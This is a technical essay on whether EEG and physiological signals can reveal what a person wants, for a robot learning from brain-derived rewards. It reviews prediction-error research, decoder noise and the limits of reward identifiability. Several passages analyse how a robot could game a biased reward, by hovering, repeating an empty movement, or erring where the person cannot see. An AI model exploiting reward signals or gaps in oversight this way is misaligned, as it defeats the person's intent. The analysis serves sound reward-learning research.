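*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes body signals as noisy, low in information, and variable both between people and within one person. It recommends combining several sensors and recalibrating for each user. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) also favours combining sensors, including pose, force and gaze, so that the system can tolerate a fault in one of them. This works best if the sensors' errors are unrelated.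 If a slammed door makes a person's pupils widen, their palms sweat and their brain respond, three sensors will produce the same false alarm.

### Value or surprise?

What a robot can learn from these responses depends on whether they distinguish better from worse or only record surprise. A *prediction error* is the difference between what happened and what the person expected. Suppose the cup is worth 10 to the woman, the bottle is worth nothing, and she thinks the robot is equally likely to bring either. She expects 5 on average, so the cup produces a *signed* prediction error of +5 and the bottle one of −5. The *unsigned* error, which ignores the plus or minus, is 5 in both cases, so the robot could not use it to work out which object she wanted.

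The brain seems to use both signed and unsigned errors. *Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement* cites studies that found dopamine cells encoding one, the other or both. Researchers disagree about which kind EEG picks up.

Holroyd and Coles proposed in 2002 that the FRN reflects a signed prediction error. If they are right, the gap between the responses to bad and good outcomes should widen when the stakes are higher or the outcome is less expected. Of seventeen early experiments that varied the size of the reward, six found the predicted widening, eight found no effect and three found the opposite.

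Part of the problem was that researchers measured the FRN in different time windows, some of which did not overlap. *A neural reward prediction error revealed by a meta-analysis of ERPs* (Sambrook and Goslin, 2015) measured 55 datasets in the same window, using the original data where available and tracing the published waveforms otherwise. The voltage difference between bad and good outcomes grew from 1.52 to 2.20 microvolts when the stakes were higher, and from 1.56 to 3.10 when the outcome was less likely. This is good evidence that the waveform contains a signed component. But it also contained responses to how large and how unlikely an outcome was, whether good or bad, and these were about twice as large.

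*Evidence for parietal reward prediction errors using great grand average meta-analysis* (Stewardson and Sambrook, 2020) later applied the same method to 33 studies with recordings from further back on the head, and found a signed effect of 0.89 microvolts, peaking at 348 milliseconds. The P300 is strongest in this area and at about this time, so activity there may not reflect surprise alone. Many of the studies were also in the first meta-analysis, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

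*Revisiting the electrophysiological correlates of valence and expectancy in reward processing* (Paul, Angus and colleagues, 2025), a large replication, tested 370 people in thirteen laboratories. Participants learned that their chance of a small prize was 25, 50 or 75 per cent, then chose one of four doors. On a scale of effect size from 0 to 1, winning or losing had an effect of 0.66 on the FRN, while expectancy had an effect of only 0.02. The P300 responded to both, with effects of 0.32 and 0.37. Surprise clearly changed the FRN only after wins, but in the preregistered time window its effect did not differ significantly between wins and losses. The FRN in this game therefore separated good outcomes from bad ones very well, but gave little indication of how much better or worse than expected the outcome was.

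In games like this, a loss is often just the absence of a win, so the FRN might reflect only whether an event occurred, not whether the outcome was good or bad. Researchers can separate these explanations by using unpleasant events, whose absence is good news. *The Feedback-Related Negativity Signals Salience Prediction Errors, Not Reward Prediction Errors* (2013) reports that unexpectedly escaping pain produced a negative deflection, just as unexpectedly missing a reward did. Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error*, found a similar pattern with losses. The response was more negative when people escaped a loss than when they suffered one. Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, also favoured surprise as the explanation after an experiment with money and painful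 shocks.

Stewardson and Sambrook noticed that four studies of this kind that favoured surprise had all been passive: participants received rewards and punishments without choosing anything. Two studies that used pain but let participants choose had favoured value. In the experiment with 61 electrodes, they therefore tested both situations in the same 45 people. Participants could win two pence or hear an unpleasant burst of noise. In the active blocks, they chose between two keys, one of which gave the better result 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent.

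When participants had a choice, bad outcomes produced a more negative response than good ones for both money and noise, as a signed signal should. When they had no choice, the responses to money and noise differed in the way the surprise theory predicts, although the response to noise did not clearly reverse. The 2015 meta-analysis also found that the signed effect depended on control. It was 2.47 microvolts when participants were following a rule they had learned, 0.88 when they were guessing and 0.07 when they were passive. The passive figure comes from only five datasets, and the same two researchers ran ten of the twelve experiments behind the learned-rule figure.

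Even a signal that looks signed may be the sum of two unsigned ones. Hoy, Steiner and Knight (2021), in *Single-trial modeling separates multiple overlapping prediction errors during reward processing*, asked 32 people to press a button when a moving light would complete a circle. They set the difficulty so that participants succeeded 83 per cent of the time in easy blocks, where losses were surprising, and 18 per cent in hard blocks, where wins were. Across all trials, the voltage at the front of the head tracked the signed prediction error about 216 milliseconds after the feedback. When they analysed wins and losses separately, they found a frontal response to losses, at 4 to 8 cycles per second, and a slower response to wins further back. Both responses grew with the amount of surprise, and their overlap looked like a single signed signal.

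This result is a bigger problem for the theory than for a decoder. If wins and losses produce patterns with different locations and rhythms, a decoder can learn to tell them apart even though neither pattern by itself rises for one and falls for the other.

The most recent evidence for a signed signal comes from how it changes with learning. In *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues*, Gao, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had 73 people learn by trial and error which symbol in a pair was more often correct. The reward positivity appeared after positive feedback in the first half of training, but when people saw the symbols in the second half, and this shift was greater in those who learned quickly. Learning theory predicts this for a signed prediction error, because a fully expected reward is no longer better than expected. However, a symbol that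 predicts a reward may also attract more attention, so the shift does not fully rule out the rival explanation. Either way, the shift is a practical problem for the robot, because once the woman trusts it to bring the cup, the cup's arrival may produce no sign of approval.

The studies suggest that EEG signals differ between good and bad outcomes, most strongly when people's own choices led to them, and that this difference overlaps with a response to surprise. The woman at the table isn't choosing anything. She cares where the arm goes, and has more reason to care about the outcome than most participants in passive laboratory tasks did, but surprise may still account for much of what the cap records.

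### Rare errors and wandering attention

Calibration can hide this problem. If the robot makes a mistake on one move in five, mistakes are rare as well as bad, and the decoder may learn to detect rarity. It will then do well in any test with the same error rate. But if the robot is new to a kitchen and gets four moves in five wrong, the decoder may start to flag the correct ones. The design that Hoy and colleagues used suggests calibrating with some blocks in which errors are rare and others in which successes are rare, and keeping only a decoder that works in both.

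The response also depends on what the person is paying attention to. Stewardson and Sambrook asked participants after one trial in twenty which symbol they had just seen, and fined them ten pence if they did not answer correctly within five seconds. Paul and colleagues excluded 19 people who said they had ignored the information about their chances. The woman will have no fine to discourage her from looking at her phone. Stewardson and Sambrook also describe a 2020 experiment in which the FRN for monetary losses reversed direction when participants were told to concentrate on the accuracy of their predictions, and returned to normal when they were told to concentrate on reward.

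Ordinary movement makes the measurement even harder. In *Recording Neural Reward Signals in a Naturalistic Operant Task*, 21 people walked around freely while an augmented-reality headset showed them rewards as holograms. Their average reward positivity was only 0.69 microvolts. The signal was statistically significant across the group, but a robot would have to detect it in one person's response to one event.

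### How often is a single reading right?

Decoders trained and tested on the same person typically classify about 70 to 80 per cent of single ErrPs correctly. The fairest measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of a decoder's accuracy on errors and its accuracy on correct moves. Accuracy usually falls when researchers apply a decoder to someone whose recordings were not used to train it. People's responses differ in timing, size and location, and some people barely show the expected pattern. Paul and colleagues could not find a measurable FRN or P300 peak in at least one condition for 66 of their participants, even after averaging.

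EEG foundation models, which researchers have developed rapidly in 2025 and 2026, are an attempt to deal with this variety. They are large neural networks that first learn general patterns from many people's unlabelled recordings, often by filling in hidden stretches of signal. Researchers then adjust them to a particular task with a smaller set of labelled examples. This could shorten calibration, because the network has already learned what blinks and loose electrodes look like. But filling in hidden stretches mainly requires modelling the strong, continuous rhythms in the recording, whereas an ErrP is weak and brief. Good results on sleep stages or seizures are therefore weak evidence that a model can detect ErrPs. The relevant test for the kitchen is balanced accuracy on single ErrPs from new people, at error rates that differ from those in training.

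### What the noise costs

Suppose the robot is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the decoder gives the correct label 75 per cent of the time in both cases. The information in one reading, in bits, is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

with p = 0.75, which comes to about 0.19. A perfectly reliable yes or no would give 1 bit, so the robot needs at least five or six readings to learn as much as it could from one honest press of a button.

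Repetition helps if the errors are independent. If each reading is right 75 per cent of the time, the majority of nine readings of the same kind of move is right 95 per cent of the time. But suppose the woman looks away throughout one delivery in five, and the readings from that delivery are no better than guesses. The decoder must then be right about 81 per cent of the time when she is watching for the overall accuracy to be 75 per cent. In that case, the majority of nine readings from a single delivery is right only 89 per cent of the time, and taking more readings from that delivery would not raise this above 90 per cent.

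Noise does more harm when errors are rare. If a robot makes 400 moves and 5 per cent are errors, the decoder catches 15 of the 20 errors but also flags 95 of the 380 correct moves. Only 15 of its 110 flags, or about 14 per cent, are true. Each reading now provides just 0.04 bits. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, because a decoder that never flagged anything would be right 95 per cent of the time but catch no errors.

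The developers could reduce false alarms by raising the score the decoder needs to flag an error. If the scores for errors and correct moves follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold at which half of the flags are true would flag 0.7 per cent of correct moves and miss about 87 per cent of errors.

### Learning from a noisy reward

A robot can still learn from labels that are often wrong, provided they are wrong in the same way everywhere. Let the true reward r be +1 if the woman approves of a move and −1 if she disapproves. The decoder turns a +1 into a −1 with probability e₊, and a −1 into a +1 with probability e₋. The average reading r̃ is therefore

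E[r̃ | r = +1] = (1 − e₊) − e₊ = 1 − 2e₊

E[r̃ | r = −1] = −(1 − e₋) + e₋ = −1 + 2e₋.

The straight line through these two points is

E[r̃ | r] = (1 − e₊ − e₋) r + (e₋ − e₊).

The first bracket is the slope and the second is a constant shift. If the decoder flags 20 per cent of correct moves and misses 30 per cent of errors, the slope is 0.5 and the shift is 0.1. The average reading is then 0.6 for moves she approves of and −0.4 for moves she dislikes. The gap has halved, so the robot needs more data. The better move still has the higher average as long as e₊ and e₋ add up to less than 1. If they add up to more, the slope is negative and the robot learns the opposite of what she wants.

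The shift does no harm if every run has the same number of steps, or if the robot's task never ends, because every policy then gains the same amount. It can do a lot of harm if the robot influences how long a run lasts. With the cautious decoder (e₊ = 0.007, e₋ = 0.87), readings average 0.99 for moves the woman approves of, but still average 0.74 for moves she dislikes. If the run ends when the robot hands something over, and discounting is negligible, delivering the cup in three good steps earns about 3, while hovering over the bottle for ten steps earns 7.4. If the decoder gives so many false alarms that e₊ is above 0.5, even good steps have a negative average, and the robot may prefer to give up as soon as it can.

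Developers who know both error rates can correct for this by subtracting the shift and dividing by the slope. With the cautious decoder, subtracting 0.863 leaves about +0.12 for good moves and −0.12 for bad ones, so the agent no longer gains by hovering.

The calculation also assumes there are only two levels of reward. Suppose the woman minds a broken glass ten times as much as a wrong turn, and the decoder flags 90 per cent of broken glasses, 70 per cent of wrong turns and 20 per cent of correct moves. The average readings are −0.8, −0.4 and 0.6. The reading for a broken glass is 1.4 below that for a correct move, and the reading for a wrong turn is 1 below it. The robot therefore treats a broken glass as only 1.4 times as bad as a wrong turn, and will accept far too great a risk of breaking a glass to avoid a wrong turn.

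A more serious difficulty arises when the error rates depend on the situation s. The slope and shift then become

1 − e₊(s) − e₋(s) and e₋(s) − e₊(s),

and a shift that varies from one situation to another is an extra reward for being in some situations rather than others. Suppose quick movements startle the woman, so that the decoder flags 80 per cent of them whether they are right or wrong. A quick move towards the cup then has an average reading of −0.6, while a slow move towards the bottle still has one of −0.4. The robot learns that approaching the wrong object slowly is better than approaching the right one quickly, and it will move slowly even when she is late for work.

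Some evidence suggests that the brain response itself varies with the situation. *Emotional Context Modulates Neural Prediction‐Error Encoding* reports that emotional context influences how the response encodes prediction errors, although it did not significantly change the average difference between responses to wins and losses in 56 people. Weber and Bellebaum (2024) found in *Prediction-error-dependent processing of immediate and delayed positive feedback* that the reward positivity was smaller when feedback was delayed. A decoder trained on mistakes that people notice immediately might therefore do worse on a mistake that the woman discovers only when she picks up the cup.

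Attention may be the most awkward case, because the robot can learn to exploit it. If the woman can't see the far end of the counter, she doesn't react to what happens there, and the decoder flags only its usual 20 per cent of moves. Right and wrong moves at that end both have an average reading of 0.6, so the robot has no reason to avoid mistakes there. Lang and colleagues described a similar problem for evaluators with a partial view, except that here the woman has not even given a judgement. More readings would only make the robot more confident in the wrong reward. To correct this, the developers would have to measure the decoder's error rates in each situation, using moves whose value to her they already knew.

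## Does adding a brain signal remove the limits on what behaviour reveals?

Even if the robot received a noise-free reading of the woman's brain response to each of its moves, it might still not know what she wants.

### The signal as one more output

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any goal fits any behaviour, because some planner turns any given reward function into the observed policy. The proof carries over to brain signals with one small change, which is not in their paper. Let the planner return two things instead of one:

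p(R) = (π, q).

Here π is the woman's policy, as before, and q gives the probability of each EEG reading after each step she takes or watches. The equation holds for any reward function R if the planner returns the observed pair (π, q) whatever R is.

Brain recordings also fail to rule out the anti-competent explanation. Suppose the woman wants the cup, and her brain produces a certain response whenever the robot goes for the bottle. The anti-competent explanation is that she wants the bottle, and this response is how her brain reacts to good news. Both explanations predict the same recordings. The greedy pair can also fit them, with a slightly stranger reward function that gives 1 for each brain response she actually has as well as for each action she takes.

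The same argument would apply to a recording of every nerve cell in her head. It shows only that an observer can't determine the goal from a recording without assuming something about how the two are related. This is also true of actions, yet people still work out from them who wants the cup.

### Looking inside

A brain recording may seem different in kind from an action because it is evidence about how the woman reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possibility using a game of poker. Alice calls with a full house, which only one possible hand can beat, although Bob has been playing very confidently. She might want his money and call because the cards favour her. Or she might be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence convinces her that he will.

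In this hand, the two goals are opposites but lead to the same action. Observing how Alice decides could distinguish them. If she wants to win, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 per cent, whereas if she wants to lose, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50 per cent.

This works only if the observer knows which quantity in the procedure estimates Alice's chance of winning. In a computer program, the variable's name might reveal this, but someone studying Alice's brain would have to establish what each pattern of activity represents. In practice, we could also watch how Alice plays when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret people this way.

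Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. *Black-box* access shows how the agent responds to every situation. *White-box* access also shows the algorithm that produces these responses. *Structured white-box* access adds what the parts of the algorithm are for, with labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". Even complete access at one level does not determine what the next level would show, since many algorithms produce the same behaviour and many sets of labels fit the same algorithm.

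Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for inferring an agent's algorithm from its behaviour, but not for deciding how to label the algorithm's parts. Someone could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences", or apply "action selector" to nearly the whole agent, which gives the indifferent planner again. He would therefore add assumptions about preferences, such as that they change more slowly than beliefs.

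A commenter replied that separating out preferences can make a description shorter. For example, when two hockey teams change ends, a description that separates each team's aim from its way of playing needs very little revision. Armstrong answered that the shortest way to divide up an agent probably won't separate preferences from everything else, but agreed that this is worth testing.

An EEG cap falls far short of white-box access to the brain. It records the summed activity of a great many cells, and the labels for that activity have to come from another source.

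### What a bridge assumption adds

Suppose we add a bridge assumption that labels the brain signal as a signed prediction error. An explanation of the person's behaviour is then admissible only if its reward function implies the errors in the recording. This rules out the explanation that the person wants nothing, because someone who wants nothing has no prediction errors. It also rules out the mirror-image explanation, whose reversed reward function implies errors of the opposite sign.

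Once the recording has revealed her reward function, the robot can infer her planner from her behaviour. If the readings show that she wants the cup but she keeps going to the wrong cupboard, the robot can attribute this to a mistake. It could not have learned that from her behaviour without some other assumption.

Explicit feedback needs the same kind of assumption. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that learning a reward function from people's preferences always requires a model of those preferences. Laboratory experiments can at least test parts of the assumption needed for a brain signal.

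Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data*, set out what such a test involves. People win prizes in lotteries while researchers measure a signal. If the signal is a signed prediction error, it must meet three conditions:

- From the same lottery, a better prize produces a larger response than a worse one.
- The same prize produces a smaller response if it comes from a better lottery.
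- All prizes that people were certain to get produce the same response.

With two prizes, any signal that meets these conditions can stand for a prediction error. *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* reports that activity in several human brain areas, including the striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, meets them. For *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, researchers used monkeys' choices between gambles to measure how much the animals valued different amounts of reward. The responses of the monkeys' dopamine cells matched the slope of the resulting value curve, which is the extra value of a little more reward.

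None of this settles whether a rise in the signal means good news or bad. Suppose the signal d equals r(z) − r(p), where r(z) is the value of the prize and r(p) the value of the lottery. Then −d equals (−r)(z) − (−r)(p), which is the prediction error of someone with the opposite tastes, so both signals pass the test. Researchers read a rise as good news because they already know from people's choices that people would rather win $50 than nothing. The bridge therefore relies partly on the Boltzmann model's assumption that people more often choose what is better for them.

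Researchers can work around this circularity by determining the signal's sign in cases that nobody disputes, such as receiving money versus receiving nothing, and then using the signal where behaviour is ambiguous. They have to assume that the signal works the same way in the undisputed and ambiguous cases.

The sensors that a robot could use have less support. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* points out that nobody can test the feedback-related negativity (FRN) against the condition about better lotteries, because that condition applies to wins and losses separately, whereas the FRN is the difference between the responses to wins and to losses.

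Body sensors have performed poorly. *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning* (Liu, Linnell and Bach, 2026) pooled eight studies with 264 participants, in which one cue preceded an electric shock half the time and another never did. It also included a new study, in which 29 people saw cues for a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a shock. The researchers measured skin conductance, pupil size, heart rate and breathing.

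All four measures responded strongly to shocks, and less strongly when a possible shock did not come. A signed prediction error should have moved them in opposite directions in these two cases, and an unsigned one should have moved them equally when a shock was as likely as not. In the new study, Liu and colleagues found no sign that the responses rose or fell steadily with the probability of a shock, as both kinds of prediction error require. A painful shock may mask subtler effects, so milder events could still produce a prediction error in these measures, but a robot's designers would need separate evidence for that.

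### The best case

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what many kinds of data reveal about a reward function. It doesn't cover prediction errors, so the derivation below is new, though it uses the paper's results.

Suppose the woman watches the robot follow some policy, and let V(s) be the return she expects from state s onwards. When the robot takes action a in s and s′ follows, her signed prediction error is

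δ(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s).

This is the formula for potential shaping, with V in place of Φ. The readings are therefore a reward function with the same optimal policies as her true one. A robot that treats each reading as a reward and maximises the discounted total will do what she wants. It doesn't need to know V, and her expectations don't have to be accurate, because shaping with any potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

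The readings leave no other ambiguity. Suppose two reward functions R₁ and R₂, with expected returns V₁ and V₂, imply the same reading on every step. Setting the two formulas equal gives

R₂(s, a, s′) − R₁(s, a, s′) = γ[V₁(s′) − V₂(s′)] − [V₁(s) − V₂(s)],

so R₁ and R₂ differ only by potential shaping, with Φ = V₁ − V₂. This much ambiguity does remain if her expectations are accurate. Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping a reward function with Φ lowers the value of each state by Φ(s), and in δ the two changes cancel.

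S′-redistribution disappears because each reading belongs to a single outcome, not to an average over outcomes. Recall the two ways of valuing a wet cup, 10 in the hand and −5 broken, or 8.75 and 0, which both average 7 and lead to the same choices. If two women with these values watch the robot pick one up, with nothing to follow, their prediction errors differ:

| Her values | Cup arrives | Cup breaks |
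|---|---|---|
| 10 and −5 | +3 | −12 |
| 8.75 and 0 | +1.75 | −7 |

The difference between the two outcomes is 15 for one woman and 8.75 for the other, which is exactly how much each prefers a whole cup to a broken one. The robot needs this difference once somebody dries the cups, because drying changes the probability that a cup breaks. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data do not rule out S′-redistribution, the learned reward does not constrain the expected reward of any action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

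The gain depends on recording reactions to individual outcomes. The average of δ over the possible outcomes is Q(s, a) − V(s), the *advantage* of an action, or how much better the action is than what the woman expected from the robot in that state. Both rows of the table average zero. Skalse and colleagues show that knowing the advantages leaves the reward ambiguous up to both S′-redistribution and potential shaping.

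*Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) describes a way of learning from human feedback that treats a person's praise or criticism as the advantage. If the woman judges the robot's decision to pick up a wet cup rather than what happens next, her judgement will not show how much she minds breakages.

Asking a person to compare options can reveal as much as a brain signal. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares short stretches of behaviour, some only a single step long, and makes Boltzmann-type mistakes. The more often she gets a comparison wrong, the closer the two options are in value. With unlimited comparisons and a known β, her answers determine the reward of every possible step, leaving no ambiguity even from potential shaping. In principle the robot could learn all of this by asking, so the case for the brain signal depends on how many questions she would tolerate.

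### What the best case requires

The robot needs her reaction to every kind of step, so it can't learn how much she minds a broken glass until it has broken one in front of her. It also has to plan with her discount factor, because otherwise the V terms no longer cancel and the result Skalse and Abate proved about discount factors applies.

V must also depend only on the state. Suppose the cup is worth 1 and the bottle 0, and on the robot's first morning the woman expects the bottle. The cup would produce an error of +1 and the bottle an error of 0. After weeks of cups, she expects a cup, so the cup produces 0 and the bottle −1. A reading of 0 therefore follows the bottle at first and the cup later. If the robot brings only bottles at first and only cups later, the bottles and cups have the same average reading. To tell them apart, the robot has to compare deliveries that she expected equally,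 or treat her expectations as part of the state.

Explicit feedback has a similar problem. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that whether trainers praised or criticised a decision depended partly on how the learner was currently behaving, as we would expect if they judged each decision against a baseline that shifted with the learner's behaviour.

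Her expectations also depend on what she believes. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on an animal experiment, reports that dopamine responses track errors relative to what the animal thinks is happening. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, mice chose between two options while a hidden state switched at random. Models that updated beliefs about that state matched the mice's dopamine release better than models without these beliefs.

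The robot can therefore still confuse what the woman believes with what she wants. Suppose her husband has swapped the cup and the bottle again, and she watches the robot head for the left cupboard, which now holds the bottle. This is equally good news to her whether she wants the cup and missed the swap or wants the bottle and knows about the swap. Her prediction error is the same in both cases, just as her own first move was. When the door opens and she sees the bottle, the error is negative in the first case and close to zero in the second, so the robot can tell the cases apart before she has moved or spoken.

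Finally, the signal must be calibrated, meaning its readings are proportional to δ. Caplin and Dean's conditions do not guarantee this, because they concern only whether one response is larger or smaller than another. Liu and colleagues note that where researchers have found a relation between neural signals and signed prediction errors, it is highly non-linear.

A decoder that outputs only +1 for good news and −1 for bad news can reward a robot for repeating a movement that achieves nothing. Suppose the gripper approaches the cup in three small steps, each of which raises the woman's expected return by 0.1, and then swings back to the start, which lowers it by 0.3. With negligible discounting, the true prediction errors add up to zero. But the decoder outputs three +1s and one −1, so the robot gets a reward of 2 per round and will keep repeating the movement at least until she stops believing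 that it is about to pick up the cup.

### Surprise without a sign

If the brain response records only surprise, the robot receives |δ| instead of δ. A derivation as short as the last one then gives a much worse result. While the woman watches a fixed policy, V(s) is simply the average of the discounted rewards she expects to follow. Replacing R with −R therefore replaces V with −V, and the new prediction error is

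−R(s, a, s′) − γV(s′) + V(s) = −δ(s, a, s′).

Reversing a goal changes the sign of every error but not its size, so an unsigned signal is identical for a goal and its exact opposite, however long the recording. Here, the woman with the opposite goal is an ordinary person who wants the other drink, whereas in the argument about behaviour she was a strange one who reliably defeats her own wishes.

In this table, the object she wants is worth 1 and the other 0:

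| Chance of a bottle, as she sees it | Wants the cup, cup arrives | Wants the cup, bottle arrives | Wants the bottle, cup arrives | Wants the bottle, bottle arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 90% | +0.9 | −0.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| 10% | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | +0.9 |

If she is 90 per cent sure she will get a bottle, getting the cup instead produces an unsigned reading of 0.9, whether it delights or disappoints her. A robot that interpreted surprise as disapproval would stop bringing the cup to a woman who wanted one but no longer expected it. According to Bucher, Yan and colleagues in *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, a large prediction error reveals that a reward was highly valued, unexpected or both.

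The symmetry breaks if she assumes that the robot will always do what is best for her, because what she expects then depends on what she wants. She is surprised only when the robot chooses the object she doesn't want, so her surprise identifies her goal. If the bottle surprises her, for example, she wants the cup.

Signed readings have a related weakness. They barely register mistakes that she expects, so a robot that makes the same mistake every morning gets the weakest correction. If she wants the cup but is 90 per cent sure the robot will bring a bottle, the bottle's arrival produces a prediction error of only −0.1. With the same noise in every reading, the robot needs 25 times as many readings to detect this as it would for an error of −0.5, and 81 times as many as for one of −0.9.

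The average reading also cannot show how good the robot is once she has got used to it. If she wants the cup and the robot brings it one morning in ten, she has one reading of +0.9 for every nine of −0.1. If it brings the cup nine mornings in ten, she has nine readings of +0.1 for every one of −0.9. The average is zero in both cases, as it is for any fixed policy if her expectations are accurate, since V(s) is by definition the average of R + γV(s′).

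The robot can still use the readings to improve. In both cases, the cup's reading is 1 higher than the bottle's, so a robot that sometimes brings each can learn which she prefers, but one that always brings the bottle gets a reading of zero every day.

### Regret and emotion

Regret could provide a different link to a person's rewards. In the post *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong imagines someone who has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. The person says they are happy after getting the sword and unhappy after getting the phone. An observer who assumes that expressions of regret reveal true rewards would conclude that the person values the sword more.

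One odd remaining explanation is that the person wants the sword, wants to hide this, and is so bad at lying that the truth comes out every time. Armstrong suggests also watching whether the person tries to get the sword. If actions and words agree across many variants of the experiment, the simplest explanation is that the person is rational.

People's words are not always a good guide, for instance when they have just opened a present from a beloved but formal relative. Armstrong therefore suggests asking people when expressed regret is likely to be sincere, or looking for the brain and body correlates of genuine regret. An involuntary response might have an advantage because it isn't an attempt to say anything, so it can't be a failed lie. The woman might thank her husband warmly for the bottle while her EEG shows that she had hoped for the cup. But as one commenter pointed out, regret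 reveals nothing about the preferences of someone who regrets every choice.

To find the correlates of genuine regret, researchers first need examples of it, and they will usually get them by asking people. Armstrong discusses this problem in a companion post on answers, emotions and narratives, also called *Normative assumptions*. He accepts that the labels used to train a system to recognise lies or emotions are themselves human answers, but argues that some answers make better starting points than others. For example, researchers could collect the labels in private, where people have little reason to lie, and then use the decoder in settings where people have more reason to. They would have to assume that regret produces the same signal in both settings.

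Emotions might also help separate preferences from mistakes. Armstrong compares three influences on what people will pay for something: they hear an irrelevant number beforehand, the seller compliments or insults them, or the seller does so while the whole world watches. Even if each changed the price by the same amount, he would call the first a bias, the second something in between, and the third perfectly rational. He suggests that people see an influence as part of what they want if it involves strong emotions or the judgement of others. A sensor that detected strong emotion could help a robot apply this rule, but it couldn't show that the rule is right.

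In Armstrong's view, no observation could remove the limits on what behaviour reveals, because normative assumptions are part of the definition of what a person wants. The claim that an error-related potential (ErrP) means disapproval is therefore partly empirical and partly normative. Experiments can test whether the ErrP follows outcomes that are worse than expected by some standard in the person's brain, but not whether a robot should serve that standard.

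Suppose a man who is trying to give up smoking unexpectedly finds a cigarette. His prediction error may well be positive, since Caplin and Dean mention growing agreement that learning through dopamine plays a part in addiction. He smokes the cigarette and regrets it an hour later. Even perfect recordings of both reactions would not determine which one the robot should follow.

### Is there more in the brain than in behaviour?

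Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes training large AI models on human brain recordings alongside the usual data. Donoso writes B(t) for a person's brain activity over time, A(t) for the person's observable actions and B*(t) for the available recordings. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so A(t) is a projection of B(t). With unlimited recordings, researchers could in theory reconstruct everything a person had written or said. Donoso hypothesises that B*(t) contains parts of B(t) that are missing from A(t), including the processes behind how people express their values.

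Brains almost certainly contain more than actions reveal, but B*(t) need not contain everything in A(t). For example, an EEG recording may not show which cupboard the woman opened, although a camera would. Donoso accepts that the overlap is only partial and wants brain data to complement other data, not replace it. Adding a recording to other data can't make a goal harder for an ideal observer to identify, because the observer could ignore the recording.

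To make the goal easier to identify, the extra information has to be about the goal. Suppose the behaviour x leaves two reward functions R₁ and R₂ open. A recording y can help to separate them only if

P(y | x, R₁) ≠ P(y | x, R₂).

Much of what an EEG cap picks up will probably fail this test. Drowsiness and muscle tension can be in B*(t) without affecting which cupboard she opens, and they are compatible with wanting either drink. Under the conditions above, signed prediction errors pass the test if R₁ and R₂ differ by S′-redistribution, but fail if they differ only by potential shaping. Calculating the two probabilities requires assuming how the signal depends on the goal, so the test itself requires a bridge assumption. Donoso acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is not straightforward.

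The way researchers train a decoder can also prevent it from revealing more about the goal than behaviour does. *NeuRL* (2022) describes a method that infers a subject's reward function from behaviour, learns to map the activity of nerve cells to that reward, and then decodes new recordings. It predicted behaviour on individual trials far better than the comparison methods did. But the decoder is trained on the inferred reward, which could be any of the rewards that fit the behaviour. If one of them includes a large potential at the kitchen counter, and some cells respond to where the subject is, a decoder could learn to reproduce that reward too. High accuracy would show that the inferred reward can be decoded from the recordings, but it wouldn't show that the inference was right.

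Some economists doubt that such data could matter. Caplin and Dean report Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's argument that choices can decide between two models if the models predict different choices, and that economists have no interest in which is true if they predict the same ones. The second part fails for a robot that is meant to help, because it should treat a woman who wants the cup differently from one who hates it but keeps fetching it.

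Caplin and Dean give an example in which an extra record does help. Someone who picks the cup over the bottle on Monday and the bottle over the cup on Tuesday may have changeable tastes, or may not have noticed the cup on Tuesday. In their theory, people look through the options in some order and take the best one they have found. If researchers can't observe the search, the theory can explain any choices. If they also record which option the person favours at each moment, they can refute the theory by finding someone who switches from the bottle to the cup and later back to the bottle. The extra record makes the theory testable because the theory already specifies how the record depends on what the person prefers.

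## Have measurements other than choices revealed preferences in practice?

The time a person takes to choose is the kind of extra data Caplin and Dean had in mind, and measuring it takes only a clock. Economists have worked out what it can reveal about preferences, and AI researchers have begun to use it. Other researchers have tried brain scans, EEG and eye movements.

### Why choice frequencies can mislead

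Suppose the woman took the bottle on 60 of the last 100 mornings and the cup on 40. In a *random utility model*, the difference in value between the two varies from morning to morning:

v = u(cup) − u(bottle) + noise.

The noise averages zero, and she takes the cup whenever v is positive. Her choices show how often v was positive, but not its average. For example, she may have preferred the bottle by 1 on 60 mornings and the cup by 3 on 40. The cup would then be better on average by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, although she took the bottle more often.

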